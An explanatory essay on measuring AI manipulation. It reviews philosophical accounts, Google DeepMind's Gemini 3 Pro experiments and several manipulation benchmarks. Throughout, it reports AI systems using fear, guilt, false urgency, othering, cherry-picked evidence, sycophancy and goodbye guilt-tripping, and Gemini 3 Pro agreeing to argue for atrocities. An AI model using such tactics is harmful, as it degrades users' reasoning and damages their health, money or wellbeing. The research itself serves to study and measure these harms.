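# Why no single metric captures AI manipulation, and why composite measures of it are hard to build

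## What manipulation is and what a measure of it would have to capture

AI manipulation is influence by an AI system that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. Researchers study it in chatbots and in recommender systems, which pick the next post or video on a platform. Developers would like a single score so they can compare models and decide whether a model is fit for release. Regulators would like one because a legal limit is easier to write and check when it refers to a number.

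Suppose two AI assistants each advise a different user on a dietary supplement they have been instructed to sell. The first assistant warns that people who skip the supplement end up in hospital and that the offer closes tonight. Its user finds this silly and buys nothing. The second assistant stays calm and cites three real studies in which the supplement helped. It leaves out a larger trial that found no benefit and the fact that the pills interfere with a medicine its user takes. That user buys a year's supply and falls ill.

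The first assistant is worse if we count scare tactics, and the second is worse if we count damage, although a defender could object that the second manipulated nobody, since everything it told the user was true. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's research on the subject with a simpler example, in which one model offers facts and the user's health benefits, while another uses fear and the user's health suffers. Almost any measure would rank those two models correctly. The supplement case is harder because the assistant that used scare tactics had the better result.

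### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Google DeepMind's later experiments build on definitions from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They call an AI output rationally persuasive if it is likely to change or reinforce what people believe, want or do, and works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A manipulative output is also likely to convince, but it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Because these effects need only be likely, an output can be manipulative even if it fails, as the first assistant's did.

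Deception is manipulation that instils a false belief, and it does not require a false statement. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. The second assistant's selection of studies works the same way, and El-Sayed and colleagues list cherry-picking among the features that can make a system manipulative. But a rater would notice the cherry-picking only if they knew about the missing trial.

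Coercion restricts a person's options. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) point out in *Online Manipulation* that it leaves the victim's judgement intact. Someone with a gun to their head understands the situation and gives in because every alternative is unacceptable.

These categories mix in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. A measure that must put the whole session in one category will miss either the evidence or the shaming.

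### Rival accounts of what makes influence manipulative

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle sorts their accounts into three rough families and finds clear cases that each one misses.

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Taken literally, this definition covers subliminal messages and hypnosis but very little of what people complain about in daily life, since people who are nagged or guilt-tripped still deliberate. If the definition is loosened to include any non-rational influence, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing well for an interview.

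Other philosophers equate manipulation with trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. This view fits Iago's treatment of Othello, but it fits nagging and peer pressure poorly because they need not fool anyone. Those cases suit a third view, which treats manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, as when a doctor lets a patient see that refusing a drug will cause displeasure. Most philosophers who discuss pressure think it is only one form of manipulation, and several settle for defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure". That definition includes both kinds of cases but does not explain why both count as manipulation.

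Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. They contrast two groups of friends. One group openly parades martinis in front of a person who ought not to drink. The other quietly posts articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that the person will see them and stay sober. On this view, only the second group manipulates, even though the person makes a better decision as a result.

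Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, rejects the requirement that manipulation be hidden. In one counterexample, a father repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She knows what he is doing, but feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk defines manipulation as aiming for someone to do, think or feel something through some method, while disregarding whether that method reveals to the person any reasons for doing so. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness", but *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) renames it "indifference" because a manipulator may plan with great care. The definition covers a politician who uses sound arguments only because they win votes. It also covers a video recommender that has no intentions, as long as its videos aren't selected because they show users their reasons.

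In a single reply, an assistant might tell a user, "I am here to sell you this, and if you fall ill without it, your children will have to nurse you." The assistant hides neither its aim nor its attempt to make the user feel guilty. The accounts of manipulation disagree about whether this reply is manipulative, and each suggests a different thing to measure.

| Account | Is the open guilt trip manipulative? | What a measure would look for |
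|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | No on the literal reading, yes on the loose one | Whether the user chooses differently after time to deliberate |
| Trickery | Only if the guilt is out of proportion to the facts | Claims and emotional appeals, checked against the evidence |
| Pressure | Yes | How often replies attach a cost to refusing |
| Hidden influence | No | What users knew about the system's aim and methods, and whether it moved them |
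| Carelessness | Yes, if the system would use guilt whether or not it revealed a reason | How the reply differs from one chosen to reveal reasons |

The comparison in the last row is the hardest to carry out. Klenk offers it as an initial idea and admits that the view could label too many generative AI systems manipulative.

Researchers also disagree about whether a failed attempt counts as manipulation. Susser and colleagues treat manipulation as a "success concept", like deceiving and unlike lying. An investigator can establish a lie by looking at the liar alone, but has to look at the victim's beliefs to establish a deception. By that standard, the first assistant manipulated nobody. Klenk replies that an act is manipulative because of the manipulator's conduct. If an act stopped being manipulation when the victim spotted the trick, victims would share the blame for failing to spot it,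 and governments might prefer educating the public to restraining the firms. This is a good argument about blame, but the two positions are easier to reconcile for measurement, since one can record the attempt and the effect separately. Because evidence about effects is often unavailable, Susser and colleagues themselves fall back on "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

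Researchers sometimes measure something broader than the manipulation they define. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that exposes manipulative tactics to users, defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user, but measures belief shift, the change in what users believe. Honest argument also shifts beliefs, so belief shift alone is not enough to establish that the steering was covert. In this study, the chatbot was already known to be manipulative because it was designed that way. The same shift would be much harder to interpret with a commercial assistant.

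Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation is adequate. Noggle reports Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation is a cluster concept, with features such as exploiting vulnerabilities or lacking transparency, none of which is necessary or sufficient. This view helps with scoring in one respect, since it lets manipulation come in degrees, but it doesn't supply the weights needed to combine the features into a score.

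### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong that manipulation does to a person's reasoning and autonomy, whether or not it works. Outcome harm is the damage that follows once the person has changed their mind or behaviour. On their account, rational persuasion causes no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm, so outcome harm alone does not prove manipulation. For example, an AI may argue honestly for a healthier diet and the user may go on to develop an eating disorder.

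Their map of harms has eight kinds:

- **Economic:** personalised scams cost people their pensions.
- **Physical:** a patient follows a model's incorrect treatment plan and misses effective care.
- **Environmental:** an AI talks farmers into using an unsafe pesticide.
- **Psychological:** a mental health chatbot keeps agreeing that nobody understands the user, who then does not seek professional help.
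- **Sociocultural:** long use of an AI companion leads to radicalisation and isolation.
- **Political:** a voting-advice chatbot persuades a user to back a candidate who campaigned against one of the user's core values.
- **Privacy:** a user gives away passwords.
- **Autonomy:** a user comes to rely on AI for major life choices and loses the habit of thinking them through.

The entry for autonomy blurs the division, since process harm is itself a harm to autonomy. A lost pension can be measured in dollars, but there is no obvious unit for a weakened habit of judgement. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, a companion paper to *Online Manipulation*, ranks the harm to autonomy as deeper than the economic harm.

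El-Sayed and colleagues concentrate on process harm, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories helps one user and endangers another who is already underweight. They also expect process harm to lead to outcome harm, because people choose less well when someone exploits their biases. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) found that the frequency of manipulative tactics did not consistently predict success in changing people's minds.

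Manipulation may not always be bad. Noggle imagines a friend who manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Many would say that the friend acted rightly on balance but that an honest method would have been preferable, which implies that something was wrong with the manipulation itself. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, since people use mild forms of it to soothe insecurities and smooth over awkward moments. If Cohen is right, a raw count of manipulative replies treats kind and abusive ones alike. A presumption against manipulation seems safer for a product that talks to strangers on a company's behalf, but that presumption is a value judgement, and it is built into any count of tactics.

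### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues divide the subject differently, into four dimensions, and find each of them difficult to measure.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can look for such an incentive by drawing a causal diagram from the system's actions to its reward. If a path passes through the user's preferences, the system has an incentive to change them. A recommender rewarded for engagement has such a path, because a more predictable user is easier to keep engaged. But a system may never learn to act on the incentive, and a language model can learn manipulative behavior without one by imitating its training text.

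Intent is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep influencing the user, but there is no agreed threshold for attributing intent. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) still describes incentive and intention as difficult to prove, and considers substitutes such as the designer's intentions or, as in negligence law, whether the harm was foreseeable.

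Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them, so an open guilt trip would score zero. The obvious way to measure it is to ask people whether they were aware, but the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) accept it as a good proxy but warn that relying on it sometimes backfires.

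Measuring harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. People change their minds without any AI, so a shift in belief during a month of use is little evidence that the AI caused it. For a recommender, Carroll and colleagues ask whether its absence would mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's product, or no platform at all. Each choice can give a different amount of harm, and the choice cannot be made from data alone.

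### The terms of measurement

Akbulut and colleagues use a measurable quantity as a proxy for each of the two kinds of harm. Propensity, the proxy for process harm, is how often a system behaves manipulatively under stated conditions. They measure it by counting manipulative cues, which are listed tactics such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency. Efficacy, the proxy for outcome harm, is how far the system changes people's beliefs or behaviour compared with a baseline. In their experiments, people in the baseline condition read information cards and never talk to the AI.

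Researchers often express an effect on a yes-or-no choice as an odds ratio. Suppose 40 of 100 people buy the supplement after talking to an assistant, and 25 of 100 buy it after reading cards. The odds of buying are 40 to 60 (0.67) with the assistant and 25 to 75 (0.33) with the cards. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2, where 1 would mean no difference. The assistant produced 1.6 times as many buyers, so an odds ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many people bought. A rise from 2 buyers in 100 to about 4 also has an odds ratio of 2, but it adds only about 2 buyers per 100, compared with 15 in the first example.

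A rank correlation shows how closely two measures agree on the order of systems, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. With n systems and no ties, the usual formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the gap between a system's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on propensity and 2, 1, 4, 3 on efficacy, every gap is one place, Σd² is 4, and the correlation is 0.6. With four models, 5 of the 24 possible orderings give a correlation at least that high, so the result could easily be due to chance.

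Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures what it is supposed to measure. A count of frightening words would penalise an assistant that truthfully warns someone about a fatal overdose. A measure of efficacy has a similar weakness, because honest arguments may have caused some of the change it measures. Akbulut and colleagues call theirs "persuasive" efficacy for this reason.

A composite index combines several measures into one number by a stated rule, such as a weighted average. A profile reports the measures side by side and lets the reader weigh them. For the two supplement assistants, a profile would show that one used several scare tactics but made no sale, while the other used none but had a customer who became sick. To combine these results into an index, its builder would have to decide how many failed scare tactics count as much as one successful half-truth.

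## The Google DeepMind study that measured manipulative behaviour and its effects separately

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study measuring both Gemini 3 Pro's propensity to manipulate and the efficacy of its manipulation. Either measure could serve as a single score for both only if the two rose and fell together. The study had 10,101 participants across nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The researchers corrected a data-filtering error after releasing the first version, so older summaries may quote different figures.

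### How the experiments worked

Participants gave an opinion, received material supporting one side, and gave their opinion again. The study randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of material. About a third talked to Gemini under "explicit steering", where its instructions were to pursue a goal, such as winning support for a policy, and to use manipulative cues. Another third talked to Gemini under "non-explicit steering", where it had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. The rest read the information cards.

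The two kinds of steering reflect different dangers. A company might write an innocent-looking prompt that only tells its assistant to promote a product, or someone might deliberately try to build a manipulative one.

The cards were also one-sided. In the policy experiments they listed six arguments for one position, and in finance they listed three points in favour of one fund and three against its rival. Efficacy in this study therefore means doing better than one-sided cards, which is a harder test than doing better than no cards at all.

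Each policy participant considered one of three national issues, such as police use of live facial recognition in the US or farm subsidies in India. Finance participants believed they were trying out an investment platform and divided a hypothetical sum ($1,000 in the US) between a stable fund and a risky one. Health participants believed they were trying out a health platform and compared two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. For example, one sleep tablet worked within 20 minutes but left 30% of its users groggy the next morning, while the other was slower and milder.

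The researchers recorded beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100. A participant who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards could "flip" by crossing the midpoint. A participant who already agreed, or who began at exactly 50, could only "strengthen" their belief by moving at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. For example, someone who started at 40 and talked to an AI arguing for 0 had to reach 20 or lower. Both outcomes are yes-or-no, so they don't record how far a belief moved. A move from 49 to 51 can count as a flip, while a fall from 95 to 55 isn't counted at all.

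The experiments also asked people to act. One kind of action cost no money: signing a petition, or asking to talk to a financial or health adviser. The other kind put participants' own payment at stake, or so they thought:

- In public policy, they could give some or all of a bonus ($3, £3 or ₹180) to a campaign group.
- In finance, they received an extra $1, £1 or ₹60 and could keep it or stake it on the strategy they had just chosen. They understood that a replay of market history would double the stake, return it or halve it.
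- In health, they could trade their bonus for a trial of the supplement, from three days for a fifth of the bonus to seven days for all of it.

The researchers had invented the campaign groups, the funds and the supplements. To keep this hidden, they barred policy participants from leaving the browser window, so the participants also couldn't look up what Gemini told them. People at home can check a chatbot's claims, although many won't.

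Some of these actions are doubtful signs of manipulation. A person who asks a professional to review a supplement before taking it is arguably reasoning well. The finance stake is also ambiguous, because participants staked their money on their own final strategy, and the measure's definition does not require that strategy to follow the AI's advice. A petition signature, by contrast, counted only if it supported the side that the AI or the cards had argued for.

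### How often Gemini used manipulative cues

To measure manipulative behaviour, the researchers consulted outside experts and chose eight cues from the earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues. Four put pressure on the user: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. Two others cast doubt on the user's own perception or on their environment, meaning the people, media and institutions around them. The last two are false promises and "othering and maligning", which means attributing bad qualities to an out-group or unfairly blaming it.

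An LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's output, read every reply Gemini gave in the policy conversations. It found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. The most common cues were appeals to fear, othering and appeals to guilt. A reply with four cues counted the same as a reply with one, so these percentages measure how often Gemini used such cues but not how intensely.

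Gemini had a side to argue for in both conditions, so 8.8% is not its rate in everyday use. The closest estimate of an everyday rate comes from simulated conversations in which another language model played the user. When Gemini was instructed only to help that user reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. The rate rose to 22.3% with non-explicit steering and 64.5% with explicit steering. Both steered rates are more than double those with real people. The researchers think this is probably because simulated users behave differently in conversation. Anyone who quotes a propensity for Gemini therefore needs to say whether the users were real or simulated.

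The researchers counted cues only in public policy conversations, because they had validated the judge only on those. The study therefore has no behaviour figures for finance or health.

The researchers tested the judge on two sets of examples, and it did much worse on the harder set. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, its accuracy was 0.948. The researchers built the harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and two people labelled each one. On this set, its accuracy was 0.573, while random guessing would score about 0.5.

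Experts and laypeople did not agree with each other either. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On a small sample of the hard cases, alpha was 0.15 between experts and the judge and −0.046 between experts and laypeople. Akbulut and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that experts agreed more with the judge than with laypeople. But 0.15 is still close to chance, which suggests that borderline cases may have no settled answer for the judge to get right.

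The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is more trustworthy than either figure because the same judge labelled both sets of replies. Labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large. The exact percentages could change considerably with a different judge or a stricter definition of fear-mongering.

### Effects in the three subjects

The table gives the odds ratio for each outcome compared with the information cards, first for explicit steering and then for non-explicit steering. Bold marks results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

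| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | **1.46** / **1.39** | **4.76** / **3.53** | 1.04 / **0.73** |
| Flipped belief | **2.10** / **1.83** | **3.44** / **3.05** | **1.42** / 0.79 |
| Petition or request for advice | **1.34** / **1.25** | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Money | 1.25 / 1.25 | **1.52** / **1.38** | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini changed beliefs most in finance. Among participants who initially preferred the other fund, 65% changed their minds under explicit steering and 62% under non-explicit steering, compared with 35% of those who read cards. Gemini changed actions less than beliefs. In finance, about 62% staked their extra money after explicit steering, compared with 52% after reading cards. In public policy, about 15% donated under either kind of steering and 12% after reading cards, a difference that could be due to chance.

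Health was the exception, with Gemini less likely than the cards to strengthen a belief under non-explicit steering. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safety training on health topics may have made it stick closely to the information in its instructions. Consistent with this, participants rated its knowledge at 2.78 on a five-point scale in health, compared with 4.06 in finance and 4.32 in public policy, and found it more repetitive in health.

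Every odds ratio in the table depends as much on how well the cards worked as on how well the chatbot did. The cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of the people who could show that outcome in health, but only 17% in finance. Gemini, when explicitly steered, did so for 59% in health and 49% in finance. Its odds ratio of 4.76 in finance is therefore high in large part because the cards had so little effect there. If the finance cards had worked as well as the health cards, the same 49% would have produced an odds ratio of about 0.7, and Gemini would have appeared less effective than the cards.

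The researchers acknowledge this problem and offer a plausible reason. The health cards were reviews by ordinary users, one of whom was "out cold in 15 minutes", while the finance cards gave analysts' views. King reports for Google DeepMind that the AI was least effective on health topics, which is true compared with the cards but does not establish that people are harder to sway about their health.

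### Differences between countries

Results differed between at least two of the countries for each of the 12 combinations of subject and outcome. Most of the differences involved India, where participants differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The UK and the US were more alike and did not differ significantly on 7 of the 12 combinations in the paper's table (9 of 14 according to its text).

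Effects on beliefs and actions also differed. In health and public policy, people in India were more likely to sign, seek advice or give up money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A ranking of countries by susceptibility would therefore depend on whether it was based on beliefs or actions.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that findings from one country may not hold in another, which is a sensible precaution, but their tests don't quite establish it. They pooled the conditions and compared how often each outcome occurred in each country, without allowing for how people there responded to the cards. If people in India sign more petitions whatever they have just read, the test would show a difference between countries even if the AI had the same effect in all of them. The stakes also differed, since $3, £3 and ₹180 are different sums with different buying power. A better test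 would calculate the odds ratio against the cards within each country and then compare those ratios.

### Whether more manipulation had more effect

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that there is "no clean mapping" between propensity and efficacy. They have two main pieces of evidence.

Compared with non-explicit steering, explicit steering more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative cue in public policy, yet none of the four outcomes there differed significantly. But explicit steering strengthened more beliefs in finance (49% against 42%), and in health it both flipped more beliefs (55% against 41%) and strengthened more (59% against 50%). The other nine comparisons across the three domains showed no significant difference.

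The researchers also examined whether each cue's presence in a policy conversation was associated with a change in the participant's belief or behaviour. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while othering and doubt about the user's environment were associated with more. No cue was significantly associated with behaviour. If these associations are causal, the total number of cues is a poor guide to impact, because some tactics would offset others.

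There are good reasons to doubt that the cues caused these outcomes. Nobody assigned the cues at random, so Gemini may have chosen them in response to the user. If it appealed to fear mostly in conversations that were already failing, those appeals would look counterproductive even if they helped. The topic could also mislead, because doubt about the news media comes up naturally in a discussion of public broadcasting, and people may hold looser opinions on that subject than on others. Longer conversations also give every cue more chances to appear.

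The researchers did not correct these correlations for the number of tests. Eight cues and four outcomes would give 32 correlations, and one or two of those should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The researchers left out cues with 100 or fewer observations, so there were probably fewer correlations than that, but the weaker ones still deserve little trust. King says only that some tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes" and calls for more research. An experiment could test this for fear by telling the model to use it with a randomly chosen half of the participants and avoid it with the rest.

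The comparison between the two kinds of steering is stronger evidence, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. In public policy, 49% of eligible participants flipped under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, a difference that was not statistically significant. A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published counts, runs from about −2.5 to +9.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible both with no difference and with one large enough to matter to a political campaign.

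Explicit steering also had a larger measured effect on all 12 outcomes, although for donations the difference was a single donor. The 12 results are not independent, because the same people contributed to several of them, but their consistent direction makes a slight additional effect more likely than none. The increase is still small compared with the increase in cues, which supports a modest version of the study's conclusion, that nobody could have worked out how many minds Gemini changed from how often it used these cues.

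It is also unclear whether the cues caused the extra effect where there was one. In health, participants found Gemini more helpful and knowledgeable under explicit steering. The instruction to manipulate may have made it less repetitive, and people may have responded to the livelier conversation. Nobody counted cues in health, so the study cannot separate these explanations.

### Honest persuasion in the efficacy measure

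Under non-explicit steering, about 91% of Gemini's policy replies contained none of the eight cues, yet it still flipped more beliefs than the cards did. Ordinary argument may explain much of that effect, because a chatbot, unlike a card, can answer a particular person's objections. Akbulut and colleagues similarly suggest that in finance, talking to the model may have helped people engage with the technical details. Some of what the study records as manipulative efficacy could therefore be the effect of good teaching.

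A reply that contains none of the eight cues can still be dishonest. The cues leave out cherry-picked evidence and most plain falsehoods, so an assistant that calmly hid an unfavourable trial result would pass the test.

The human experiments had no condition in which an AI simply tried to help, which would have shown how much of the effect came from talking to a chatbot at all. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) included such a condition in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. They randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant, an assistant with a hidden objective, or an assistant with a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. Participants faced hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a nonexistent product or self-blame as a way of coping.

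In the financial decisions, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant, compared with 28% with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 36%). In the emotional decisions, they did so in about 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. Giving the assistant a hidden objective greatly increased harmful choices, and adding the tactics produced no visible further increase.

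This agrees with Google DeepMind's policy results, and it comes from a different team using a different design. The study is also much smaller. Its 233 participants were spread over six groups, averaging fewer than 40 each, so a moderate effect of the tactics could easily have gone undetected. Sabour and colleagues did find a difference in how people rated the options in the financial decisions. Compared with the neutral assistant, ratings shifted further away from the good option with the tactics (0.84 standard deviations) than without them (0.59). In the emotional decisions the order was reversed, at 0.54 with tactics and 0.66 without.

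The participants' comments suggest one reason why manipulative tactics might not make an assistant more persuasive. In the financial decisions, 13% of those whose assistant had only a hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 29% of those whose assistant also used the tactics. Pressure may persuade some people and make others wary, and an average over both groups would show little change.

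The two studies also differ in what they count as an effect. In Sabour and colleagues' scenarios, one option was good and the others were harmful, so a shift toward the assistant's goal counted as a shift toward a worse decision. The Google DeepMind tasks had no right answer. The stable fund may suit a cautious saver and the risky one a young investor, and reasonable people disagree about farm subsidies. Efficacy in that study measures movement toward the AI's goal, and treating it as a measure of harm requires the further assumption that people were better off where they started.

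### What the results imply for a single score

Akbulut and colleagues say their framework produces "harmful manipulation profiles" rather than "uninterpretable singular numerical scores". Their results give good reason to report both the cue rate and belief change. In public policy, the cue rate alone would have made explicit steering look more than three times as bad as non-explicit steering. If they had reported only belief change, the two would have looked nearly the same, and the extra process harm would have gone unrecorded.

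The word "uninterpretable" is stronger than the evidence supports. Composite indexes normally combine measures that give different results, since there would be little point in combining measures that always gave the same one. The difficulty is choosing the weights, and these experiments did not test any weighting.

They also tested only one model, Gemini. Changing its instructions is a reasonable first step, but it doesn't show whether models that manipulate more often also change more minds. Developers need to know this to compare models, and calculating a rank correlation requires testing several. King also cautions that behaviour in a controlled setting need not predict behaviour in the real world.

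Google DeepMind had already assessed the same model in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The report applies the company's rules for severe risks, which set capability thresholds that call for extra precautions. It mentions both process and outcome harms but concentrates on outcomes, on the grounds that the framework is about what models are capable of. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at manipulation than a baseline without generative AI, but showed no significant increase over earlier models and did not reach the alert threshold. The summary gives no figure for how often the model tried to manipulate anyone.

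## Measuring what the AI does: how manipulative behaviour is counted

To measure how often a model manipulates people, researchers choose a list of tactics, write scenarios, decide how much pressure to put on the model, produce conversations, label them and compute a rate. Each choice can change the rate, sometimes by more than the difference between two models' rates.

Four public tests count manipulative behaviour differently. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts and counted "dark patterns", a term from web design for features that steer users against their own interests. For *ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote conversations between a chatbot and a user, and seven paid annotators labelled 553 of them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval,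 which counts attempts to persuade a simulated user on 600 topics, whether or not they succeed. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 scenarios.

| Test | Conversation | Labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench | One prompt and one reply | LLM judge, yes or no for each pattern | Patterns in 48% of replies on average, from 30% to 61% by model |
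| ChatbotManip | At least 10 turns, with one model writing both sides | People, on a seven-point scale | Manipulation in 84% of conversations when told to manipulate, 75% when told to persuade, 10% when told to help |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | Three rounds with a simulated user | LLM judge, yes or no for each reply | Many models argue for crimes that they refuse to help with |
| CogManip | Four rounds with a simulated user | LLM judge, 0 to 10 for each strategy | Four models average above 30 points out of 150 |

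### The list of tactics

Kran and colleagues count six patterns. Brand bias is favouring the developer's own products, and user retention is fostering a sense of friendship with the user. Sycophancy is bending the truth to suit the user's views, and anthropomorphism is posing as a person. Sneaking is changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing or summarising it. The sixth, harmful generation, covers requests such as an essay praising starvation diets. Writing that essay may be wrong, but it hardly manipulates the user who asked for it. Dropping harmful generation and recalculating the averages from the published rates moves Gemini 1.5 Flash from the seventh-highest score to roughly level with GPT-3.5 Turbo for the second-highest.

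Kran and colleagues left fake urgency and fake scarcity off their list because they thought chatbots rarely used them. Google DeepMind's list of eight cues includes both. An assistant that invented deadlines could therefore do well on the first test and badly on the second.

Raters agree more when they have a narrow list of behaviours to look for. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined only companion apps' replies to users saying goodbye, looking for tactics such as suggesting that the user is leaving too soon. Its two raters agreed almost perfectly, with a coefficient of at least 0.91 for every app. Five apps used such tactics in 13.5% to 59% of replies, and a sixth, Flourish, never did. The reported average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish; including it would lower the average to 31%. These figures are probably reliable, but they don't measure what the apps do in the rest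 of the conversation.

Contro and colleagues had raters label conversations using seven everyday tactics drawn from Noggle's work. The raters agreed more on whether a conversation was manipulative than on which tactics it used. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.61 for manipulation in general. For single tactics it ranged from 0.59 for peer pressure down to 0.17 for "negging" (making people feel bad about themselves and implying that compliance would fix it). Alpha can look low when most items have the same label, so Contro and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this. It was 0.80 for manipulation in general but only 0.24 for gaslighting, or making people doubt their own judgement. Raters saw gaslighting more often than any other tactic when a model had been told only to persuade (56% of conversations), but that figure is not very reliable because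 they agreed so little on what counted as gaslighting.

Kowal and colleagues count any content with the apparent goal of shaping someone's beliefs or actions, rather than working from a list. Their count therefore includes honest argument. Every model they tested persuaded freely on harmless topics, such as whether cake is better than pie. In this test, an attempt is troubling because of its topic, so a high score on terrorism shows that a model will argue for terrorism, but not whether its arguments are manipulative.

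### Scenarios and pressure

Kran and colleagues wrote their prompts to elicit dark patterns. To test for user retention, they used prompts in which users describe a miserable day, say they have nobody to talk to and ask for a friend. Models showed the pattern in 77% of replies. Some of those replies may simply have been kind, and few everyday requests resemble these prompts, so the overall rate of 48% does not estimate how often people encounter dark patterns. All 14 models tested also date from 2024 or earlier.

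Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest correcting for artificial prompts by multiplying a model's failure rate by how common such requests are in real conversations. They apply this to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, which failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. Self-harm made up 0.05% of real queries and sexual content 5.93%. Multiplying gives about one self-harm failure per 90,000 queries overall and one sexual-content failure per 110, about an 800-fold difference. (The paper prints a lower product for sexual content, apparently an arithmetic slip.) Nobody has comparable figures for how often users put a chatbot in a position to manipulate them.

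The instructions given to the model matter at least as much as the scenario. In ChatbotManip, replacing "be helpful" with "be persuasive" raised the share of conversations judged manipulative from 10% to 75%, and naming a manipulative tactic added only nine points. An ordinary sales prompt might therefore produce most of the manipulation that a malicious one would. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, but newer models may be better at persuading without manipulating.

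Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, ran the Attempt to Persuade Eval on three newer models, using topics such as mass murder, torture and child abuse. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted to persuade. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, whereas its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied in 35% of cases.

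The instructions in that test included a line describing it as a research study and another urging the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two lines, Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75%. Changing how much the model reasons before it answers made a larger difference. Its rate was about 90% at the low setting and 25% at the high one, while the rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 didn't change with this setting. A developer could truthfully publish any of these figures for Gemini 3 Pro. Kowal and colleagues are right that the differences don't alter the comparison, since even 25% is far above its rivals' rates. But if the rivals scored 30%, the choice of figure would determine whether Gemini 3 Pro ranked above or below them.

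### Simulated users

Most of these tests use a language model in place of a person. Kowal and colleagues checked how much this matters by having GPT-4o try to persuade two different simulated users on the extreme topics. With the same judge, GPT-4o attempted persuasion in the first round 64% of the time when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 71% of the time when Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The user speaks first, so a difference in the opening message was enough to change how often GPT-4o refused.

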